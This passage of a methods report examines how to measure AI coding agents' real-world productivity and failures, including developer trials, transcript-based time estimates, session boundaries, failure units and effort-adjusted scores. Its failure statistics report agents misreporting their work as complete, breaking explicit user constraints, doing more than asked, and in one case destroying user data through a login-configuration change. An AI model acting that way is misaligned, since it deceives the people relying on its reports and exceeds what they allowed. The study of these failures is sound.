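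Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of time saved.

That result is now out of date, because the tools date from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the design. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a large saving for some developers and also with no saving.

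The main difficulty was that developers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
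|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Eight, withholding two that AI speeds up | 16 | 13 | −19% |
| Six, withholding all four that AI speeds up | 12 | 12 | 0% |

The random assignment works in every row, but it provides no information about tasks that never entered the trial. Some developers also refused to take part, probably those who expected the most from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made refusing easier.

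Other problems arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks meant to be done without it. If people abandon the slow tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Some participants also said that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of time alone would miss.

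The time spent on each task became harder to measure as developers began working on something else while an agent ran. A developer who starts two agents on separate tasks at nine o'clock and finishes both at eleven might report two hours for each task, or one hour for each. The trial needed a time for every task, but when tasks overlap, there is no obviously correct one.

METR concludes that the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI and that developers were likely faster with it in early 2026 than a year earlier. The selection problems point in that direction, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

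### Trials with other designs

One alternative is to randomise people instead of tasks, so nobody has to switch back and forth. This makes recruitment harder, since keen users will not want to give up AI for the whole study. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. It gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

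The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. The extra projects may still lead to publications, since six months is a short time for a social science paper, or people may have started more than they can finish. An evaluation that counted only projects started would have shown a clear gain.

The trial measures the effect of offering a coding agent to people who could already use other AI tools, so it does not compare AI with no AI. In the control group, 25% used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code, and the gaps for analysis and robustness checks were similar. The trial also excludes enthusiasts by design. Anthropic followed about 250 earlier adopters separately and found that they produced more research than non-adopters, but they may well have been more productive to begin with.

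METR has since tried giving everyone AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active working time for the same task of speeding up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

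Everyone in this trial keeps access to AI, so nobody needs to refuse to take part, and the shared task makes progress easy to compare. But the trial measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of using AI over using none. It also covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure as a number, and the same 1.8 would be much harder to establish for a legal brief.

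Researchers can use companies' own records to make comparisons without asking anyone to join a trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at firms that have adopted the tools with the change over the same period at firms that have not adopted them yet. For example, if output rose by 12% at the adopters and 5% at the others, the estimated effect would be 7 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

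Chen and Stratton found that agents made coding more productive but that software output did not rise to match. The delay came at code review, where a colleague reads changes before the firm accepts them. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. A session that is quick and pleasant for the developer can therefore leave someone else with more to do. That extra effort is part of the work, but neither the transcript nor the developer's own hours include it.

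### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Trials are slow and expensive, and transcripts are plentiful. A researcher at METR tested whether one could replace the other, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, the method calculates

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI.

The method measures time with AI from the transcript, by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, an LLM judge reads a condensed transcript and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The estimate excludes work that the user rejected and time spent setting up the agent. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

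These numbers are far higher than anything in METR's trials. METR treats them as a "soft upper bound" on the real benefit, and the online shop developer's session shows why. Suppose the judge allows one hour for the faster export and three for the overnight job. Her eight messages fill at most eight ten-minute windows, or 80 minutes. The method therefore gives a factor of at least 3 (four hours divided by 80 minutes), which suggests that AI saved two thirds of her time.

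If she could have fixed the export herself in an hour, the 90-minute session lost her half an hour. The estimate was wrong for three reasons. The judge credited the overnight job, which she deleted after the session. She had seen the fault before, so she was quicker than a typical engineer. The estimate also left out ten minutes that she spent reading or waiting without typing.

The hardest error to correct is the choice of task. AI makes some jobs so quick that people do them for the first time, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard. If the dashboard takes an hour with AI and would have taken ten by hand, the time savings factor is 10, even though nobody would have spent ten hours on it. METR had human time estimates for eight of one staff member's pull requests. The equivalent of three and a half of them would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated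 time without AI. If that extra work were worthless, a factor of 10 would fall to 5.3. The work is presumably worth something, so the right figure would be higher, but it isn't in the transcript.

People also use agents for only part of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours (4 × 4 + 4) instead of 8, so the overall factor is 2.5.

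The judge was reasonably good at the narrower task of estimating time. On 34 examples with human estimates, its answers were usually within a factor of two or three of them, though mostly too long. That is accurate enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 10, but not to show whether a new model had improved someone's work by 20%. The person with the highest factor also ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Parallel work may have saved that person time, or it may have let them do more jobs of little importance.

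A METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent estimated that AI made their tasks three times as fast but increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, so neither figure is a very reliable measurement. The gap between them is more informative because the same people gave both answers.

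Counting output has the same weakness as counting hours saved. Kwa (2026), also at METR, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model, if code output rises by a factor M and coding used to take up a share β of the work, total output rises by

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8, because the other half of the job has not sped up. If AI also uses 1.83 lines where a person would have used one, a figure Kwa takes from METR's first trial, code has really increased about 4.4 times and U falls to 2.1. The model assumes that people divide their time sensibly, which is doubtful if coding with AI is more fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions, but the calculation shows how an eightfold rise in code could mean roughly a doubling of useful work.

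### Field studies beside benchmarks

Field studies capture users' choices about what to attempt and what to keep, which benchmarks leave out by fixing the task. But without a fixed task, field studies often can't compare models on the same test.

Without random assignment like Agent Arena's, that loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong model outperforms a weaker one on both routine jobs (90% success to 85%) and hard jobs (60% to 45%). If 80% of the jobs users give the strong model are hard, but only 20% of those they give the weaker model are, the strong model will succeed on 66% of its jobs overall and the weaker model on 77%. A benchmark with equal numbers of routine and hard jobs would put the strong model ahead, by 75% to 65%. But it would not show that people had started attempting harder work, which may be the strong model's greatest benefit to them.

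METR's first trial was unusual because developers chose their own tasks and the trial compared their work with and without AI. This design was possible only while developers were willing to do half their tasks without AI. Agent Arena users also choose their own tasks, but there is no comparison with unaided work. For people who already rely on AI, there may no longer be an easy way to measure what it adds to the work they would choose to do.

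An employer can learn some of what a field study would show by building a benchmark from its own jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general benchmark results. Such a test is more relevant to the employer than a public leaderboard, but its tasks are fixed and it doesn't measure how much a colleague would have helped the model.

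Field data can also improve a benchmark by showing how much each kind of work should count. If a share wₖ of the team's requests is of type k, and a model succeeds on a share sₖ of them, a suitable overall score is

S = Σₖ wₖsₖ.

In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts asked for an explanation of existing code and 12.1% asked for new code, whereas most coding benchmarks test changes to code. Suppose 60% of a team's requests are for explanations and 40% are for changes. One model succeeds on 70% of explanations and 90% of changes, and another on 85% and 80%. A benchmark of code changes would rank the first model higher, but weighting the scores by the team's requests gives 78% for the first and 83% for the second.

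Session logs leave out the jobs people don't trust AI with, so a team that bases its weights on logs alone will give those jobs no weight, even if a new model could do them. METR's second trial had the opposite gap, because developers withheld the jobs they wanted AI for. Asking people to note for a week or two what they did without AI, and why, would fill much of the gap in the logs.

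## Session boundaries and units of failure

Anyone who reports how often sessions fail has to decide where each session begins and ends, and what counts as one failure. Either decision can change the reported rate severalfold, even if the agent stays the same.

### Where a session starts and ends

The simplest rule is to treat each log file as a session, but a log usually runs from when someone opens the tool to when they close it, so it may cover several jobs or only part of one. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found that the median session had five user messages with Claude Code but only one with OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex users may have been handing over complete jobs or opening a new session for every request. In the second case, Codex would show fewer failures per session simply because its sessions were shorter.

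The number of goals matters in a similar way. Suppose an agent meets each goal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a session fails if any goal is unmet. The chance that a session with five goals fails is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41,

compared with 0.10 for a session with one goal. An evaluator who cut such logs at each new goal would bring the failure rate down from 41% to 10%. It is safer to report both the share of goals met and the share of sessions that met all of them.

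Deciding what counts as a goal takes some judgement. The online shop developer asked for an overnight job and then for tests of it, which could be one goal or two. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model look for users who changed their minds, they told it to list every distinct goal and then consider whether these were sub-tasks of one objective. The same two steps would work for dividing a log into goals.

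Retries cause the opposite problem, because they spread one goal over several logs. A user whose session has gone wrong may open a new one and paste in a better request. If the new session works, scoring the logs separately gives one failure and one success, although the user experienced something closer to a single success that took two attempts. The second log alone also makes the agent look as if it succeeded at once, when the user may have been able to write the better request only because of the first attempt. To score such logs together, an evaluator can link them when the same person returns to the same goal in the same project within, say, a day.

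Failures seem to carry over from one session to the next, but differences in project difficulty could account for most of the effect. Tang and colleagues found failures in 52% of coding sessions that followed a session with a failure in the same project, and in 34% of those that followed a session without one. If half of all projects had a failure in 65% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and nothing carried over between sessions, the corresponding figures would be 54% and 34%.

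*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole series of sessions with the same user. It gives a simulated user 20 problems, one per session, and three lasting preferences, such as wanting short answers with the main points at the end. The agent doesn't know these preferences at the start. Each time the user has to insist on a preference counts as one failure, so an agent that needs the same reminder in every session collects 20 failures, and one that remembers it collects one. An evaluator who looked at each session separately would treat the first and twentieth reminders as equally bad.

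People who run several agents at once have overlapping sessions. METR counts each ten-minute window once per person, however many sessions are active. To measure a single session, it divides each window equally among the sessions in which the person typed something, so a session's result depends on the person's activity in other sessions. In the most extreme case, the judge estimated that work from a session with two user messages would have taken 785 minutes without AI, and the time savings factor was 196. That implies about four minutes of the person's time (785 ÷ 196). If both messages had fallen in one window with no other session active, the factor would have been under 80. Time totals are therefore more reliable for a person's whole day than for one session.

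Evaluators also have to decide how long after a session to check what became of the work. METR's judge reads each transcript in isolation, so it would credit the shop developer's deleted overnight job. Linking sessions to commits helps, but one session may feed several commits and several sessions may feed one. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match sessions to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases, and they limited their figures for code survival and cost to those cases. Checking every session's work after the same period, such as two weeks, would catch work that people soon undo.

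### Abandoned sessions and silence

SWE-chat's average success score of 73.2 out of 100 leaves out completely abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If abandoned sessions were a share *a* of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be

(1 − *a*) × 73.2,

which gives 65.9 for a share of 10%, 58.6 for 20% and 51.2 for 30%. Nobody knows the true share. A score of zero may also be too harsh, since someone can throw away the code after learning that an approach won't work. If abandoned sessions deserved 30 points on average, a share of 20% would lower the overall score only to 64.6.

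Leaving abandoned sessions out of the record is a greater risk when comparing agents, because it can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A averages 73 on its recorded sessions and agent B averages 78, but users abandon 10% of A's sessions and 25% of B's. Counting the abandoned sessions as zero lowers A's average to 65.7 and B's to 58.5. The best protection is to record every session from the moment it opens, whether or not it produces a deliverable.

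Even with complete records, someone has to interpret the sessions that end without comment. METR's estimate of time saved covers only "net successful" work, so its judge needs rules for deciding what succeeded. The judge gives credit for a request if the user approves the result, builds on it or moves to a new topic without complaint. It gives no credit for work the user rejects or drops in favour of something else. A question about the output does not count as a failure unless the user then objects. The estimate also leaves out the time spent fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced.

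These rules make sense for measuring time saved. If a developer asks for one design and then decides on another, a person working alone would not have needed to build the first, so building it quickly saved no time. But it would be unfair to score the agent zero for that work, because the first design may have been exactly what the developer asked for. An evaluation of the agent should separate work that people abandon because it is bad from work they abandon because they want something else.

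A user's silence is harder to score. METR's instructions include an example in which the agent fails, the user leaves and the request scores zero. Even so, the judge tended to count a request as a success when the user quit without objecting. METR compared the judge's time estimates with people's, but did not separately check how accurately it distinguished successes from failures.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, interpret some of the same behaviour in nearly the opposite way. They sort failures that users don't mention into eight types, and the most common is the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation. But people also leave abruptly when they have what they came for. Evaluators can avoid guessing by labelling these sessions "unknown" instead of success or failure. If 60 of 100 sessions are clear successes, 15 are clear failures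 and 25 are unknown, the success rate is between 60% and 85%. Asking a random sample of users from the unknown sessions whether they got what they needed would narrow the range.

### What counts as one failure

The eight-turn session at the online shop shows how much the unit matters. Two versions of it could have the same transcript. In one, everything is as the developer believes. In the other, the agent wrongly told her in turn three that the new query leaves out cancelled orders, and she accepted this, so the shop starts billing customers who cancelled. No test covers this, and she doesn't notice.

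| Unit | Everything as it seems | Hidden billing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad response | 3 | 4 |
| Turn with pushback | 4 | 4 |
| Earliest step that doomed the task | 0 | 1 |
| Failure episode that the user mentioned | 3 | 3 |
| Failure episode, mentioned or not | 3 | 4 |
| Unmet goal | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Failed session | 0 | 1 |

The three bad responses come in turns one, two and five, and the hidden fault adds a fourth, the false explanation in turn three. Counting bad responses exaggerates repeated mistakes. If the summary in turn eight included the same false claim, the total would rise to five. The method also undercounts faults that share a response, such as the broken test and the billing fault in turn two.

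The developer pushes back in turns two, four, five and six. The last two objections, an interruption and then a correction, concern the same library, so one problem is counted twice. The total also depends on the developer, since a more patient one might have let the agent finish and objected once. Most seriously, the count is the same in both versions, even though in one of them the shop is billing customers for orders they cancelled.

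Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, provide a formal definition of the step that doomed a task. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step *t* is a "decisive error" if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. This method gives at most one failure per session, and none when the task succeeds, so it leaves out the effort the developer spent on the wrong export and the broken test.

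With the hidden fault, the decisive error ought to be the step in turn two that wrote the faulty query. However, the definition also adjusts the actions after the correction "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would make the wrong export in turn one decisive, because a run with no mistakes from turn one onwards would have no billing fault either. Evaluators who use this unit should correct only the one mistake and let the rest of the run follow from it, including the user's messages in a session. The developer would have typed a different second message if the agent had picked the right export, so the transcript alone can't show how the corrected session would have ended.

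The user's five goals were a faster invoice export, an answer about cancelled orders, an overnight job, tests for that job and a summary. The billing fault spoils the first two, so one mistake counts as two unmet goals. Counting goals also hides effort, since a goal that took many corrections still counts as met. Counting failed sessions is even coarser, because a session with one flawed invoice query counts the same as one that produced nothing useful.

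A failure episode covers one breakdown, however many turns it takes. The interruption and the correction about the library belong to the same episode. The faulty query and the false explanation also form one episode, because a single correction would have dealt with both. One drawback is that someone has to decide where each breakdown ends. Another is that an episode that takes ten messages to fix counts the same as one that takes a sentence. Recording the number of messages for each episode solves the second problem. It is also useful to count unmet goals alongside episodes, to capture what the user ended up with as well as what went wrong along the way.

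### Failure episodes in real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues counted failure episodes, which they call "misalignment", in 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public projects. About 28% of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn eight may refer to an instruction in turn three. It described each episode and supported the description with quotations and turn numbers. Episodes counted as separate if they differed in the instruction broken, the fault or the developer's correction.

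The instructions limited the model to problems that developers had corrected or objected to, but it often flagged others. A second pass, in which GPT-5.4 checked each claim against its quotations, kept only 16,118 of 29,896 candidate failure episodes. About 42% of the rejected records were mostly the model's own criticisms, with no sign that the developer minded. The other 58% depended on things the log didn't show. The most common were claims that the agent had not done something, when the log might have left the action out.

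The wording of the second pass mattered too. When the researchers removed the list of reasons for rejecting a record and left only the general criterion, the share of records kept rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the additional records by hand, and 27 were false.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. The model's input had included only shortened versions of long agent turns, so the researchers reran the method on the full text of 30 sessions. The two sets of episodes largely agreed, with 82% overlap, but some episodes depend on how much of the log the model is given.

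The shares below add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes had more than one symptom.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer said not to |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when asked to divide a list into pages |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete just before it crashed |
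| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than asked | 10.20% | Changed a presentation's format when asked why one slide was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Used syntax that the developer's command line didn't support |

Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 failure episodes per user message in command-line sessions, whereas the developers in SWE-chat push back in almost half of their prompts. One episode can include several objections, Tang and colleagues kept only well-supported cases, and the pushback figure includes some changes of mind. Failure rates of 5% and nearly 50% can therefore describe quite similar sessions.

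Episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them, but because the overall rate fell, neither necessarily became more common.

According to the judge's labels, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent changed the configuration of a login system and destroyed existing user data. A plain count gives that episode the same weight as the endless scrolling, so an evaluation also needs to measure severity.

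Severity was among the hardest things to label. The two experts agreed on it for 71 of 100 test episodes, and the judge matched their final labels on only 64. If the judge labelled about 90 of the 100 as causing only wasted effort or lost trust, as it did in the full dataset, the experts must have disagreed with it on at least 26 of those, because the other 10 episodes could account for at most 10 of the 36 mismatches. The experts may have thought that some of these episodes did no harm and that others did real damage. The 90.5% figure is therefore much less certain than it looks.

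### Failures that nobody mentions

Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that developers noticed and mentioned. If a developer fixes a line in the editor without mentioning it, the failure isn't counted. An agent can therefore get a lower failure count because its users are careless, or because its reports make bad work sound finished.

Failures that developers don't mention also distort the mix of recorded failures. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small coding error themselves. Suppose developers mention 80% of violated constraints and only 40% of faulty code. The true ratio would then be 38.33 ÷ 0.8 to 17.82 ÷ 0.4, or about 48 to 45, making the two problems almost equally common even though constraint violations appear more than twice as often in the table.

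Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 to find the missing failures. It identified failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. But most of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of silent failures was 50%, which is a better guide for working sessions.

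The models in those conversations are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still silent. The lower failure rate is informative, but the failures were almost guaranteed to be mostly silent because no user was there to react to the new answers.

Open failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see an error. Responses that missed the user's goal without anyone remarking on it were more typical of creative writing. Counts based on complaints are therefore likely to miss more failures in fields where faults take longer to show. The screen recordings of professionals at work also suggest that these counts miss failures, since some people rebuilt or discarded the AI's output without mentioning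 it in the chat.

### Failure analysis from benchmark transcripts

Benchmarks can count failures that a user might not notice or report, because the evaluator knows what the result should be. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts of several agents working together on set tasks. Their classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. A run fails if it misses the task's objective.

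No user takes part in the MAST runs, so the transcripts don't show users changing their minds, having their corrections misunderstood or wasting time on reading. MAST suits a team that wants to repair its agents, but a team would learn more about what it is like to work with them from episodes in real sessions, even though those episodes miss failures that nobody mentions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Those accuracy figures come from models that are now old, but the experts' uncertainty suggests that some failures have no single obvious cause.

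*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest fatal mistake as its unit of failure. It describes agent-level accuracy as a coarser measure than step-level accuracy, because a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. In a session with a single agent, naming the agent is trivial, so only the step is worth predicting.

Some methods find the cause of a failure more reliably than reading the log. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) mentions two that an earlier project, AgenTracer, used. Counterfactual replay means correcting a step and running the task again to see whether the result changes. Fault injection means adding a known mistake so that its location is certain.

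### Writing and testing a codebook

A codebook is the set of written rules that people or LLM judges follow when they label sessions. The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. Set the boundaries before labelling anything. Write down when two logs belong to the same session, how long to wait before checking what happened to the deliverable, and which label a silent ending gets.

2. Choose the unit and the evidence it requires. Tang and colleagues asked for a quotation with a turn number and a visible objection from the developer. If an objection isn't necessary, require something else that another person can check, such as a failed test or a broken instruction. Otherwise labellers will record their own preferences, as GPT-5.4 did.

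3. Have two people read about 100 failures without any categories, then combine their lists. Include "other" and "cannot determine". Tang and colleagues' judge could not determine the cause of 27% of episodes, and without that option it would have had to guess.

4. Write rules for difficult cases, especially for splitting and merging episodes. After the agent built endless scrolling, the developer only asked how to reach the next page. The codebook should say whether that is an objection. It should also say whether a constraint has to be explicit. Tang and colleagues' definition requires this, yet their own example of a violated constraint is the login system, where they write that the agent should have inferred it. For severity, questions of fact such as "Did the agent delete or publish anything?" are probably easier to answer consistently than a general scale.

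5. Try the rules and revise them. Tang and colleagues labelled all their episodes provisionally, then read ten from each subcategory to see what needed splitting or merging. They revised four subcategories in the second round and merged one rare one in the third, after which they needed no more changes.

6. Test agreement on new material before anyone discusses it. For SWE-chat, two annotators worked on ten examples until they agreed, labelled 90 more separately, and then settled their differences to produce 100 reference labels. They agreed on 94% of messages when deciding whether a message was pushback, and on 89% when they also had to choose the kind.

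7. Check whether labellers find the same number of failures, as well as whether they give them the same labels. Two people can agree perfectly on the category of every episode they receive and still disagree about whether a session contains two episodes or five. Give both of them the same complete sessions and compare their lists. Tang and colleagues did something similar with two models on 500 sessions. GPT-5.4 found 340 valid episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 found 362, though similar totals don't guarantee that the episodes were the same.

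8. Plant some known failures in good transcripts, including a few that the user never mentions, and leave other transcripts clean. This shows what the codebook misses and how often it raises false alarms. Then fix the version, and relabel the old sessions whenever a rule changes.

Agreement figures need care in steps six and seven. If nearly all sessions are fine, two people who label at random will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

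κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each call 95% of sessions fine. They would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentages because kappa can be very low in such cases even when people rarely disagree. It is best to give both figures, along with how often each label occurs.

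High agreement can also come from shared information. When Potts and Sudhof's two AI annotators read the transcripts, they reached a kappa of 0.62 on whether and how visibly a conversation had failed. They reached 0.84 when they read only a short report of signals that three models had found in the conversation. Because both read the same report, they could agree just as well if it was wrong.

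## Scoring the result and the user's effort

Suppose two developers use an agent to produce identical fast invoice exports. One sent a single message, read a short reply and ran the tests. The other corrected the agent four times, read three wrong versions and spent an afternoon on it. An evaluation that scores only the export gives both sessions the same score, although anyone would prefer the first. Researchers have tried subtracting the user's effort from the quality of the result, dividing quality by effort, multiplying quality by a second score, and reporting effort separately. These methods can rank the same sessions in opposite orders.

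### Subtracting cost from success

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, combined success and cost for spoken dialogue systems such as train timetable services. Their formula is

performance = α·N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ·N(cᵢ).

Here κ measures how well the details exchanged in a call, such as the departure city, match the correct ones, after allowing for chance. Each cᵢ is a measure of effort, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that κ and the effort measures share a scale. Evaluators choose the weights α and wᵢ by asking callers how satisfied they were and using regression to find the weights that best predict the answers. They can then score further dialogues without a survey.

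Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 callers. Agent A checks details explicitly, while agent B assumes it heard correctly and moves on. A is more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls contain 27 repair utterances on average against 10. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its score is

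0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44.

B scores +0.44, and the less successful agent wins. For A to win, success would need almost three times the weight of repairs.

The formula gives a repair the same weight whether the call succeeds or fails. That may be wrong, since ten corrections are probably more annoying to someone who ends up without a train. Walker and colleagues accept that satisfaction data might require a different formula, and they warn against applying weights from one task to another. For example, weights from timetable calls are little help in predicting whether a lawyer would rather accept a missing clause or do another round of drafting.

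Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, keep the subtraction but give quality and cost equal weight:

P = z(Q) − z(C), where C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens.

Q is the score, from 1 to 5, that an LLM judge gives the deliverable. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The agent's tokens count half because people usually read faster than they write.

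They applied the formula to three tasks from Collaborative Gym (travel planning, data analysis and writing the related-work section of a paper). They also applied it to a new study in which 42 students tested a hypothesis and made a chart with GPT-5.1. Among travel plans with the top mark, the number of weighted tokens ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference.

The upper figure probably overstates the user's effort. If the agent wrote nearly all of that text, its output would be about 120,000 tokens, the length of a novel, and users are unlikely to read that much to plan a trip. A five-point scale also gives the same mark to plans that differ somewhat in quality. Still, in the other tasks too, measured effort often varied at least tenfold between sessions with equal marks.

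More interaction went with better results in some tasks and worse results in others. The correlation between quality and the amount of interaction was +0.55 for related-work sections, +0.27 for travel plans, −0.13 for data analysis and −0.48 for charts. The negative correlation for charts may arise because students send more messages when their code keeps failing, rather than because long conversations make charts worse.

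These correlations also change what P measures. If r is the correlation between quality and cost, the correlation between P and quality is

√((1 − r) ÷ 2).

If we treat the published rank correlations as ordinary ones, this gives 0.86 for charts and 0.47 for related-work sections. P largely measures quality in chart-making, but in related-work writing it often penalises the sessions that produced the best text. Imai and colleagues warn against a universal penalty on length for this reason. Their formula compares sessions only within a task, which removes differences in typical length between tasks but does not fix this problem.

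Another limitation of z-scores is that they only show how a session compares with the others in the sample. If every session took far too much effort, the average score would still be zero. A few sessions that took enormous effort also increase the standard deviation, which makes ordinary differences in effort count for less.

Imai and colleagues tested how much their rankings of Collaborative Gym sessions depended on how they measured effort. The rankings correlated at 0.77 or more when they varied the weight on agent tokens from 0.5 to 2, and at 0.70 or more when they used turns or other token counts. Some of that agreement is inevitable because every version contains the same quality score. The tests also didn't vary the equal weighting of quality and effort, which is the assumption most likely to change a ranking.

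Fitting the weights to users' ratings, as in PARADISE, would avoid that arbitrary choice, but the weights would depend on what users were asked to rate. Among sessions of similar quality, Collaborative Gym users were somewhat less satisfied when the session took more effort (a correlation of −0.24). The students, however, were more confident in their results after sessions that took more effort (+0.41), and four other ratings had no reliable link with effort. If evaluators fitted the weights to confidence, more effort would probably raise a session's score.

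### Reporting corrections separately

In SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues keep correctness and steering apart. Their measure of steering is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges.

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. In a nudge, the user only implies doubt, for example by asking a sceptical question. New requirements, approvals and ordinary questions are not counted.

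The online shop developer's session would score 3, for the wrong export, the failed test and the unwanted library. If she had asked "Do we really need a new library?" instead of objecting, it would have scored 2.2. The measure therefore depends on how blunt the user is, although using the same simulated user for every agent reduces that problem. The measure does not penalise an agent when the user has a new idea, but it leaves out the effort of reading and checking.

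The table gives their full results from June 2026. A run passes if its mark is at least 0.85 out of 1. The pass@1 column gives the share of runs that passed, and the pass² column gives the share of tasks on which both runs passed. A task counts as a stable solve if the average of its two marks is at least 0.85.

| Model | pass@1 | Stable solves | pass² | Average mark | User Correction | Minutes per task |
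|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 59% | 52% | 0.801 | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% | 48% | 0.763 | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 58% | 46% | 0.755 | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 0.735 | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 49% | 35% | 0.729 | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 38% | 29% | 0.679 | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 34% | 26% | 0.630 | 2.17 | 36.2 |

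GPT-5.5 passed more often than GLM-5.2 but needed slightly more correction. The difference of 0.06 is one extra correction every 17 sessions, which few users would notice. They would be more likely to notice the waiting time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same pass rate and User Correction, but GPT-5.5 took less than half as long. Some of the difference in time may come from the servers that ran the models.

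### Dividing success by messages

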